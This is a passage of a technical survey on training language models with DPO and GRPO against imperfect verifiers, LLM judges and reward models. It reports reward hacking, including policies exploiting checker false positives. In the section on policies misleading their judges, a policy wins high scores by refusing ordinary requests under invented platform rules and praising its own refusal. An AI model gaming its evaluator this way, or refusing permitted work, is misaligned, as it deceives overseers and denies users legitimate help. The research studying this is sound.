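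Whole-group errors are also the mildest kind they tried. Inverting the results of individual responses at a rate of 10% lowered Qwen3's score by 3.6 points and the 9-billion-parameter GLM4's by 3.9, compared with less than one point for whole groups at the same rate. They ran most of these settings only once or twice. The pair calculation suggests why independent errors are worse. Swapping 10% of pairs leaves 80% of DPO's average update at any difficulty, whereas independent errors at a 10% rate leave only 49% of it at $p = 0.1$, because many of the new pairs contain two wrong responses.

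In other experiments, the effect of random noise varied widely between models. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO while flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions, and it reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs used GRPO without clipping, and restoring clipping raised the score of a noisy run by about 6 points.

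Results on Qwen models need extra caution. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while real rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards contain no information about correctness, so the gain from them cannot be due to a verifier. Researchers disagree about the cause. The model may have been trained on the benchmark, since it could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, and Llama models improved little or got worse. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the literature may overstate how well training tolerates noise.

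### Whether false positives or false negatives cost more

In code experiments by Rad and colleagues, also in the survey, false positives lowered performance more than false negatives did at the same $J$. With $J$ at 0.3, a model reached 14.6% when most errors were false positives and 16.0% when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8% without noise. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mitsuhashi and colleagues found the opposite on GSM8K.

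Plesner and colleagues varied the rates of false rejection and false acceptance separately, but their design cannot show which error is more harmful. For each group of responses, they decided at random whether to reject all the correct ones and, separately, whether to accept all the incorrect ones. If only one of these happens, every response gets the same reward and the group gives GRPO no information about correctness. If both happen, the incorrect responses are rewarded above the correct ones. Exchanging the two rates therefore leaves the training signal unchanged. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advising practitioners to put precision first, but Plesner and colleagues say the experiment does not support a general preference.

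The difficulty of the problems could explain much of the disagreement. If either the false positive rate or the false negative rate is 10% and the other is zero, $J$ is 0.9. On a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time, false positives cut $s$ to 0.53, while false negatives leave it at 0.99. On a prompt that it solves 90% of the time, these two values are reversed. Errors do the most damage when they mislabel responses of the more common kind, because these then mix with the few responses of the rarer kind. GRPO shows the same pattern less strongly because it divides by the standard deviation. On the harder prompt, its update keeps 69% of its size with the false positives and 94% with the false negatives.

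This fits both results, since GSM8K is easy for current models and Rad's problems were hard for the model. It is a conjecture, because the experiments also differed in other ways. If it is right, the more harmful error can change during a single run, from false positives early in training to false negatives once the policy solves most of its training problems.

### Errors that a policy can learn to exploit

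Bad pairs cancel out only if the checker's errors are random. A real checker is a fixed program that usually gives the same answer the same verdict. If the wrong responses it accepts share a feature, every pair of two wrong responses trains the model to produce that feature more often.

Suppose 2% of the responses to every prompt are wrong but share a feature that makes the checker always accept them. On a prompt that the policy never solves, 8 samples yield a pair 15% of the time, and every such pair promotes the feature. If training raises the share of responses with the feature to 20%, the same prompt yields a pair 83% of the time. The whole training set reinforces the feature because it works on every problem, whereas a correct solution to one problem may not help with the next. Once every response has the feature, every response passes, so there are no more pairs from which the policy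 could unlearn it.

Random errors at the same 2% rate would produce just as many bad pairs at the start, but they would not push the model in a consistent direction that training could amplify. The initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome.

The controlled evidence comes from reinforcement learning. In arithmetic experiments described by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues trained against checkers with deliberate false positives. One false positive that the policy could easily reach reduced pass@1 from 85.6% to 0.6%, and another held it at 64.3%. When the checker accepted the faulty answers only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. The damage was greater when the accepted error was more common at the start and when it earned more reward relative to an ordinary answer.

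Some fixed errors do little harm because the policy does not learn to produce more of them. In a 2026 experiment by C. Zhang, weak MBPP tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out tests. The share of wrong programs that passed the weak tests did not grow over 800 training steps. Wrong answer keys are worse than random flips but rarely catastrophic. When Zhu and Kang replaced correct keys with the model's own wrong answers, accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of keys replaced and by 9.8 points with all replaced. Pass@k for k above 1 fell below the untrained model's.

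Measuring exploitation directly requires knowing the true quality of every response. Arunkumar and colleagues used a task outside mathematics and code where this is possible: a model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked an action, and a program computes exactly which reasons mattered. They trained models of about 4 billion parameters with a method close to GRPO, using either the exact score or a flawed one. Training on the exact score raised true quality on held-out policies from 0.731 to 0.871, averaged over two runs. Training with one overly generous checker raised the checker's score to 0.940, while true quality fell to 0.667.

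Before training, the group measured each checker's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two responses. For DPO this is close to the share of reversed pairs, but it counts ties as half an error, while DPO skips them. For a given selection error, generous checkers did about 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones, after adjusting for training steps that had no signal. A repetition with different software gave a ratio of 3.2, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The damage was much smaller in the repetition, between 0.02 and 0.10 for the same generous checker, compared with 0.22 in the original runs.

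In experiments with GRPO, checkers that gave wrong scores but mostly ranked responses correctly did little harm. The same should hold for DPO, which uses only the ranking. An exploitable error would probably spread under DPO too, since both methods reinforce whatever the verifier accepts. We can't infer from these experiments how fast DPO would collapse, or whether a fixed reference model would slow the collapse.

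### Correcting for known error rates

If a trainer knows the error rates, it can adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived two such corrections and tested them with GRPO on mathematics. The backward correction replaces the verdict $\tilde r$, which is 1 or 0, with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f_+}{1 - f_+ - f_-}$$

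With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, an accepted response gets a corrected reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Correct responses then average 1 and incorrect ones average 0. However, the correction divides by $J$, so the corrected rewards become large and noisy when $J$ is small.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $f_-$. It multiplies the gradient of an accepted response's log-probability by $f_-$ and that of a rejected one by $f_- - 1$, here 0.2 and −0.8. Correct responses are accepted 80% of the time and rejected 20% of the time, so their average weight is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$. Incorrect responses get an average weight of −0.7. Lowering only the probability of incorrect responses is enough, since the probability they lose goes to the correct ones.

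Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by having TinyV recheck a sample of the rejected answers. The table gives average pass@1 over six mathematics benchmarks. It also includes runs that used the recheck to change the reward directly, without correcting the gradient.

| Model | Rule-based checker | With second check | With forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
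| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain checker. It also helped when errors depended on the format of the answer, even though this breaks the assumption behind it. In that test, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3% to 17.6% with uncorrected rewards and rose to 31.9% with the forward correction. But the corrected runs also skipped GRPO's usual normalisation, which would have cancelled the backward correction, so some of the gain may come from skipping it. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction did not help when wrong answer keys were taken from a model's own errors, even when it had the true error rates.

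These corrections do not transfer directly to DPO. The backward correction still ranks accepted responses above rejected ones, so it changes no pair. The forward correction weights each response separately, while DPO's loss compares two responses. A DPO version would have to give less weight to pairs with less reliable labels, much as Prasad's group did using the sizes of its majority votes.

### Rechecking rejected answers

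A second check of rejected answers can correct false negatives, which are most of the first checker's errors, but by itself it lowered the average for three of the four models in the table. The second checker's false positives could be the cause. Of 1,000 responses to a hard problem, suppose 100 are correct and the first checker wrongly rejects 10 of them. A second checker that accepts all 10 but also accepts 3% of the 900 wrong responses adds 27 false positives. In DPO, the share of rejected responses that are correct would fall from 1.1% to zero, but the share of chosen responses that are wrong would rise from zero to 21%. If half of the responses were correct and the first checker still rejected 10% of them, the second checker would recover 50 correct responses and add only 15 false positives.

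Others report better results. According to Gupta and Joshi, TinyV's developers gained 2.6 to 2.8 points in their own training runs, with 6% more time per step, but did not report its false-positive rate. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points with a similar combination of rules and a model, which increased training time by 25.7%. For online DPO, the calculation suggests limiting the second check to problems that the policy already solves fairly often. Another cautious option is to drop any answer the two checkers disagree about, so that it is neither a chosen nor a rejected response.

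### Testing and repairing the checker

Developers can also test a checker before using it in training. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated difficult cases and ran them through deliberately faulty checkers and stricter versions. The faulty checkers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers and 56% of wrong programs, while the stricter ones accepted none. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the false-positive rate from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical comparison cut it to zero. For code, checking returned values and adding hidden tests removed all false positives.

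Ray tested answer checkers on adversarial cases and did not train a language model. Math-Verify, the checker that Lanchantin's group used, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers and all 40 correct ones. A stricter checker built on SymPy accepted all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, but it could parse only 76% of the responses, compared with 90% for Math-Verify. Some of Math-Verify's errors reflect Ray's stricter rule about where an answer must appear. Because the cases were adversarial, the rate of 10 in 60 does not contradict the near-perfect precision that Huang and colleagues measured on ordinary responses.

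Arunkumar and colleagues recommend a similar test of how a checker ranks responses, and they advise developers who have to choose to make the checker too harsh rather than too lenient. The pair calculation supports that advice for hard problems.

In Zhang's study, fixing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrong programs that the tests had let through. Repairs also need checking, because in another audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution. Occasional access to a trusted checker is a weaker remedy than repairing the tests. Egashira's group found that using one every 10 steps turned lasting plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using one every 2 steps.

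A checker that passes before training still needs monitoring, because the policy's mistakes change. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, use DPO-trained models to show how such a measurement can mislead. On GSM8K, a response succeeded only if it met two conditions, including putting the answer in a required format. They measured how often a learned format checker scored a successful response above a failed one, where 50% is chance.

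DPO raised the share of successful responses from 30% to 65%, while the format checker's score fell from 92% to 51%. On failures of format alone, the checker scored 99.7% before DPO and 99.5% after. Its overall score fell because the share of failures that had the right format but failed for another reason rose from 16% to 96%, and a format checker can do no better than chance on those.

The experiment did not add errors to the labels, so it does not show how well DPO tolerates label noise. Its results are a reason to test each part of a checker on the failures that part should catch, and to keep old examples of those failures after the policy stops producing new ones.

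## Verifier labels compared with judge and reward-model labels

Checkers make mistakes, but so do the judges and reward models that could replace them. It helps to consider separately how often a judge picks the response that a verifier accepts, how good a policy becomes after training on each kind of label, and how much each kind costs and which problems it covers. High agreement with a verifier is a poor predictor of how good the trained policy will be.

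### Agreement on pairs with a known answer

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on pairs built much as online DPO builds its pairs. The team had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times, ran a checker on the answers, and kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. This gave 350 pairs, including 56 in mathematics and 42 in coding. Each judge saw every pair once in each order, and the team counted contradictory verdicts as wrong.

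GPT-4o, prompted to write its own answer first, picked the correct response in 75.0% of the mathematics pairs and 59.5% of the coding pairs. Models trained to reason at length did much better. At its highest effort setting, o3-mini scored 87.5% on mathematics and 100% on coding.

A judge that guesses at random each time agrees with the key in both orders only 25% of the time, though Tan and colleagues treat 50% as chance. A judge that always picks the first response scores zero. Very low scores, such as the 13% of a fine-tuned judge called PandaLM, are therefore more likely to reflect position bias than a preference for wrong answers. Reward models score each response separately, so chance for them is 50%. Four of the five that the group tested scored exactly 50% in coding but 66% to 84% in mathematics.

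The group also had four models solve the same problems directly.

| Accuracy (%) | Mathematics, solving | Mathematics, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.9 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

(The paper prints 63.3% for Llama's solving score in mathematics. That is not a whole number of 56 problems, and the paper seems to have swapped it with the score for reasoning puzzles.)

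Over all categories, a model's judging score was close to its solving score, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. In the table, however, every model judged mathematics better than it solved it, and judged code worse than it wrote it. A model that cannot solve a mathematics problem may still spot a false step in someone else's solution. To reject a program, it has to find an input on which the program fails and work out the output without running it, whereas a test runner executes the program on test inputs.

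Models also seem to have particular trouble recognizing their own mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on pairs from its own answers. Claude's pairs were also somewhat harder for GPT-4o, but the gap was much smaller (53.9% on Claude's pairs and 56.6% on its own). A policy that labels its own pairs in online DPO is likewise judging its own answers.

In 2025, whether a judge reasoned before its verdict was still the main factor separating accurate judges from inaccurate ones. On *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), judges that did not reason at length, including Claude 3.5, scored below 60%, and the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B beat a specialised judge with 70 billion parameters. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that judges trained only on whether their verdicts are right do not learn to judge code correctness reliably, and that also rewarding sound reasons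 for the verdict worked much better.

The judges of 2026 can have excellent average scores and still do poorly on a subset of answers. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) had them classify answers as correct or incorrect. The table shows their results at default settings, overall and on the subset of about 140 answers where they made most of their errors. A lenient error is when a judge accepts a wrong answer.

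| Judge | Accuracy, all answers (%) | Accuracy, weakest subset (%) | Lenient share of errors in that subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0 | 83.0 | 58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.1 | 63.1 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.2 | 57.1 | 88 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.1 | 70.9 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93.9 | 34.0 | 97 |

Of GPT-5.5's 53 errors, 52 were in this subset. Lenient errors are false positives, which do the most damage in DPO on problems the policy rarely solves. The best judge here is not the newest or strongest model. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, likewise ranks Claude Opus 4.7 below the smaller Sonnet 4.6 and concludes that being good at generation does not directly make a model good at judging.

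A judge that has the correct answer only needs to check whether a response matches it. GPT-5 did this with the official answers to mathematics problems in *KCSAT-ML* (2026), and agreed with exact matching on 99.3% of 70,431 responses. *KCSAT-ML* reports no systematic tendency in the 483 disagreements, though GPT-5 was more lenient in 351 of them and stricter in 132. Difficulty matters more when judges have no reference answer. On *AgentJudgeBench*, which covers tasks where a model calls software tools, agreement with the true labels fell 1.5 times as fast with difficulty when judges had no reference, and on hard tasks all six judges scored between 77% and 82% regardless of size.

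Adding more judges helps less than it would if they were independent, because strong models tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies, about the same as between two Gemini models. Six frontier judges provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. Adding five weaker open-weight judges, whose errors were different, raised this to 3.8.

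### Why self-judging did little for reasoning

In self-rewarding training, introduced in early 2024, the policy scores its own responses and trains on the resulting pairs. Pang et al. noted the same year that such iterative methods had worked well for general instructions but typically improved reasoning little.

Poor accuracy is one likely reason, and the pairs without a right and a wrong response are another. Let $p$ be the chance that a response is correct and $a$ the chance that the judge picks the correct response when only one is. The share of random pairs that the judge orders correctly, minus the share that it reverses, is

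$$2p(1-p)(2a-1)$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $a = 0.57$ this is 0.07, and for $p = 0.1$ it is 0.025. A perfect verifier scores 1 on the pairs it labels, because it labels only pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. If the judge also picks the longer response 60% of the time, regardless of correctness, the same difference for length is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. Training would then push the policy toward longer answers three to eight times as consistently as toward correct ones, which could easily improve chat scores without improving mathematics.

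Self-judging errors are also unlikely to be random. If a policy treats adding 20% as the way to undo a 20% discount, the same mistake leads it to produce a wrong answer and then label that answer correct.

### The same pairs with different labels

The cleanest training experiment would change only the labels and keep the prompts, responses and algorithm the same. Such experiments appear to be rare in mathematics and code. DPO-VP comes close, and reports that one round of DPO helped whether a reward model or an answer checker selected the pairs.

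In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) labelled the same pairs from two general benchmarks, LLMBar and RewardBench 2, in three ways: with a judge's verdicts, with a probe, and with each benchmark's own "gold" labels. The probe is a small classifier that predicts the better response from the judge's internal activations. Unlike the verdicts, it needs some human labels to learn from. For each benchmark, they trained a small policy with DPO on each set of labels and measured its accuracy on held-out gold pairs.

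| Pairs, judge size and policy size | Verdict labels (%) | Probe labels (%) | Gold labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, 7B judge, 1.5B policy | 46.3 | 78.7 | 82.5 |
| LLMBar, 7B judge, 3B policy | 62.5 | 77.5 | 86.3 |
| RewardBench 2, 7B judge, 1.5B policy | 90.6 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| RewardBench 2, 9B judge, 1.5B policy | 94.0 | 95.1 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench 2, 7B judge, 3B policy | 92.3 | 93.4 | 96.3 |

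Gold labels gave the best results in every case. The LLMBar pairs are adversarial, with the worse response written to look better, and the judge picked the right response only 53% of the time. DPO on the judge's labels left the smaller policy below chance, while DPO on the probe's labels closed about 90% of the gap between the judge-label and gold-label results. The LLMBar row uses 80 test pairs, so the probe-label and gold-label results differ by three pairs.

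Length makes these results hard to interpret. Always picking the shorter response scores 80% on LLMBar, and a classifier that uses only length scores 96% on RewardBench 2. The policies trained on gold labels scored little or no higher than these baselines, so they may have learned mostly about length. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested the probe with length and eight other surface features removed, and it still reached up to 69% on LLMBar, but they report the DPO scores without this adjustment.

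Their result on JudgeBench matters more for mathematics and code, because length predicts almost nothing there. Averaged over 50 open-weight judges, verdicts that combined both orders were right 54.5% of the time, and the probe was right 54.0% of the time. When these judges could not tell a correct solution from an incorrect one, a simple probe could not find the answer in their activations either. Running the tests or comparing the answer with a key supplies information that the model may not contain.

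### Policies that mislead their judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a policy trains for a long time against a judge. They used general instructions and treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold-standard judge, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores, either directly or after written reasoning. They then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO against each small judge, and had the gold-standard judge score the results.

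| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given grading criteria | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | stayed low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | became very high |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | became very high |

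Agreement here is 100 times Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Agreement did not predict the outcome, since the 4B reasoning judge agreed less with the gold judge than either 14B judge did. In nearly every run, the policy ended with almost the maximum score from the judge it trained against. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the fall in the gold judge's scores, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent it.

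After training against the 4B reasoning judge, a Llama-3.1-8B policy earned its high scores by refusing ordinary requests, such as writing a short essay. It claimed that platform rules forbade the request, made up the text of those rules, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. The group found this pattern in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. The trick still worked after they rewrote the gold judge's prompt to target it.

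The refusals also earned high scores from a judge that had no part in training. With GPT-4.1 judging, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that using one family of judges for both training and evaluation makes the test circular, and recommends an unrelated judge, human ratings or a checkable task instead. In this case an unrelated judge did not catch the problem, but an answer checker would have rejected the refusals because they contain no answer.

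Liu and colleagues did not run DPO, but in DPO a judge that scores the refusal highest would make it the chosen response. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used online DPO and varied the source of the labels while keeping the prompts, starting policy and training budget fixed. On a harmlessness task with a small, weak reward model, policies often won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting point, and some lost over 10 points of accuracy on standard benchmarks. A stronger reward model led to milder trade-offs. Because the benchmarks have answer keys, they revealed a loss that the win rates had missed.

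### What each kind of label covers and costs

A judge can rank responses that a verifier labels the same. It can rank a sound solution above one that reaches the right answer by luck, a readable program above an obscure one that passes the same tests, or a failed proof with one gap above one with five. It can also label written proofs, which an answer checker cannot handle.

A judge's JudgeBench score doesn't measure how well the judge finds errors in the steps of a solution. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* points out that this is a different ability from telling right final answers from wrong ones, and that each needs its own test.

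Verifiers are much less sensitive to presentation. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), swapping the order of two responses changed a generative judge's verdict on 22% of items. The preference of a reward model, which scores responses one at a time, changed on 0.2%. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language models used as verifiers, including GPT-4o, accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase promising to solve the problem step by step. In an example from the original DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two replies to "what is 7 plus 2" and preferred a bare, incorrect "11" to a rambling reply that gave the correct answer, nine.

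Judges can also favour their own writing. *RankJudge* notes a strong bias of this kind in GPT-5.5, which had generated the benchmark's conversations. A checker's label does not depend on who wrote the answer or how long it is. Its labels can still favour short responses if these are more often correct, as probably happened in Meta's runs with a fixed reference model.

Checking two answers against a key costs almost nothing, and running tests takes processor time. A judge must run a language model for every label, but this can still be inexpensive. In *RankJudge*, the open-weight Gemma 4 31B cost $0.0023 per comparison, less than a tenth of the price of the top-ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro. At that rate, judging one pair per prompt in both orders would cost about $294 for 1,000 updates of 64 prompts each. The actual cost depends on response length.

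Reasoning judges take a lot of compute to run at scale. Liu and colleagues ran theirs on 32 GPUs for about 120 hours, as many GPUs as they used to train the policy. Judging in pairs made GRPO roughly six times slower, because a group of 8 responses contains 28 possible comparisons. DPO with one pair per prompt suits pairwise judges better because it needs only one comparison, or two to cancel position bias. With a judge, DPO could also use two samples per prompt instead of the 8 or more needed to find a success and a failure with a verifier, but many of those pairs would carry no information about correctness.

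### Checker first, judge for the rest

A hybrid can reserve the judge for responses the checker cannot parse. In *KCSAT-ML*, simple rules recovered a final answer from 74.1% of the responses to problems with whole-number answers, so a judge would have been needed for about a quarter of them. The 99.3% agreement was measured only on responses the rules could parse, and the judge may be less accurate on the rest, which are oddly written.

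The judge can also recheck responses that the checker rejects, although Cai and colleagues got better results when they used the second check only to estimate the checker's error rate. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 responses, and a judge rechecks a random 120 of the 600 rejected ones and accepts 15. Scaling up gives an estimated 75 wrongly rejected responses and a false-negative rate of $75/(400+75)$, or 16%, with a fifth as many judge calls as rechecking all 600. If some of the judge's 15 acceptances are mistaken, the estimate is too high.

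Tan and colleagues used a stricter combination to build JudgeBench. They checked every answer with both an automatic checker and GPT-4o-mini, and discarded those on which the two disagreed. They inspected the disagreements by hand and found that formatting had caused them. For DPO, this filter removes some pairs but keeps correct solutions with unusual formatting out of the rejected responses.

A judge can also rank responses that have all passed. If a checker accepts 3 of 8 responses, it provides 15 pairs, and a judge can add up to 3 more among those 3. If all 8 pass, the judge can still provide pairs for a prompt that DPO would otherwise skip. A biased judge could train the model to write longer or more ornate correct solutions, but it could not rank a failing response above a passing one. The gains may be small where accuracy is the only goal, as they were in the pDPO experiments, which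 used a process reward model to rank correct solutions.

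## Experiments outside mathematics and code

Most requests to a language model have no answer key or test suite, but verifier labels can still help. A developer can train the model on mathematics or code and hope that it also improves on other tasks, or can check part of another task automatically, for example with a program that counts the words in a reply.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) sorts tasks by what determines the right output. In a fully verifiable task, such as arithmetic, the prompt alone determines it. In an ideally verifiable task, such as answering a factual question, the prompt and some missing information would together determine it. In an unverifiable task, such as creative writing, no added information would settle what is correct. A single request can combine all three. If the request is for a 50-word poem about the first Moon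 landing, a program can count the words and the facts can be checked in a reference work, but the poem's quality depends on the reader.

### Transfer between mathematics and chat

Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, on chat, or on both. The chat prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. They tested the models on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge.

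| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Chat training lowered the model's MATH-500 score by 12.4 points. After mathematics training, both chat scores rose a little. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that there is no transfer in either direction, which seems too strong. Arena-Hard rose by 7.1 points after mathematics training, almost a third of the gain from chat training, and the 95% intervals before and after do not overlap. But both chat benchmarks contain some mathematics and code prompts, as the group points out, so the model may have improved only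 on those.

The AlpacaEval column may have the wrong heading. In the study's main chat results, the starting model scores 21.3 on AlpacaEval and the chat-only model scores 60.1, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table instead lists 32.0 and 62.8, which match the two models' scores on Arena-Hard with an older judge, GPT-4-1106. If the whole column has this error, both chat columns report Arena-Hard scores, from different judges, and the study has less evidence about transfer than it seems to.

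### Why the order of training matters

When chat training came last, it erased all the model's gains in mathematics. Its MATH-500 score fell from 58.7 to 33.3, slightly lower than after chat training alone. When mathematics training came last, the MATH-500 score recovered to 54.7 and the Arena-Hard score rose from 50.4 to 62.3, although that stage used no chat labels.

Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that training with verifier labels improves mathematics and code skills that also raise scores on the chat benchmarks. The gains are consistent with this. Mathematics training raised the starting model's score by 11.3 points on MATH-500 and 7.1 on Arena-Hard, and the chat-trained model's by 19.7 and 11.9. The ratio between the two gains is about the same for both models, though with only two models this could be chance.

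Training on mathematics and chat together looks like the safest choice. The mixed model's MATH-500 score was within the noise of the mathematics-only model's, and its Arena-Hard score was 6.7 points above the chat-only model's. This does not prove that mathematics helps chat, because the chat-only run used 1,000 chat prompts and the mixed run used 50,000. The run that trained on mathematics and then chat used 100,000. A chat-only run with as many prompts would have separated the effect of mathematics from the effect of more prompts.

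DPO makes it easy to mix labels from verifiers and reward models. A verifier returns 0 or 1 and a reward model can return any number, but each prompt contributes at most one preference pair either way, so the two scales don't have to match. The group used twice as many mathematics prompts as chat prompts because about half of the mathematics prompts yield no pair.

Fresh samples also mattered when the labels came from a reward model. With GPT-4o as the judge, offline DPO on chat scored 38.2 on Arena-Hard and online DPO scored 50.4. GRPO scored higher than online DPO on Arena-Hard (54.3) but lower on AlpacaEval (55.0 against 60.1). Refreshing the generating model only every 100 updates, which worked well in mathematics, was too unstable with the chat settings. Responses also grew longer during training because the reward model gives longer responses higher scores. The group tried to limit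 this by using a length-adjusted reward to choose checkpoints.

### Instructions that code can test

Some instructions are easy to check, such as "keep your response under 20 characters". Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, had a language model write the checkers. Their method, AutoIF, works as follows:

1. People write a small set of instructions with one constraint each, and a language model produces variations.
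2. The model writes several checking functions and several test cases for each instruction.
3. The group keeps a function only if it runs and gets more than half of the test cases right, and a test case only if more than half of the functions get it right.
4. The model translates each function back into an instruction. A second model compares this with the original, and the group discards the instruction if the two contradict each other.
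5. The group attaches the surviving instructions to real user questions, and a language model generates responses.
6. For offline DPO, the chosen response passes more than half of the functions and the rejected one passes none. For online DPO, the policy writes new responses, and the average pass rate ranks them.

The online version proceeds in iterations, so it is closer to iterative DPO than to a method that draws fresh samples at every update. The table shows results for Qwen2-7B with two models writing the training data and the checkers. IFEval tests constraints that code can check, and its column gives the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint. FollowBench includes open-ended constraints that a strong language model has to judge.

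| | IFEval (%) | FollowBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.6 | 52.3 |
| **Data from Qwen2-72B:** fine-tuning | 44.5 | 53.3 |
| Offline DPO | 44.7 | 54.0 |
| Online DPO | 46.6 | 56.6 |
| **Data from GPT-4:** fine-tuning | 52.9 | 55.1 |
| Offline DPO | 59.3 | 54.4 |
| Online DPO | 59.5 | 55.7 |

Results depended far more on which model produced the data than on whether DPO was offline or online. With Qwen2-72B's data, online DPO solved about ten more of IFEval's roughly 540 prompts than offline DPO, and with GPT-4's data about one more. GPT-4's data also included more preference pairs (15,000 compared with 4,000), so better checkers may explain only part of the difference in results between the two datasets.

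These runs also test transfer from constraints that code can check to constraints that it cannot. With GPT-4's data, offline DPO after fine-tuning raised the IFEval score by 6.4 points but lowered the FollowBench score by 0.7. Transfer looked more promising in the larger models. When Qwen2-72B-Instruct was trained on its own data with online DPO, its FollowBench score rose from 62.9% to 67.5%, while its IFEval score rose by only 1.9 points. Llama-3-70B-Instruct showed the same pattern. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and code did not fall for either model.

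No model takes part when the functions label a new response, so these are verifier labels, but the functions themselves contain the model's judgement. If the instruction asks for fewer than 20 words, back-translation should reveal functions that count characters instead. It will probably miss functions that count "well-known" as two words, because the translated instruction would read the same as the original. Removing all the filters cut the online DPO score on IFEval from 46.6% to 44.4%, which is no better than fine-tuning on the filtered data.

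A response that passes may also be useless. For example, "Yes." meets a constraint to answer in under 20 characters, whatever the question. To avoid conflicts between questions and constraints, Dong and colleagues had a language model rate how well the two fit together and dropped examples that scored below 8 out of 10. But only the functions rank new responses during online training, so an evasive reply that meets the constraint can become the chosen response.

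### Questions with a reference answer

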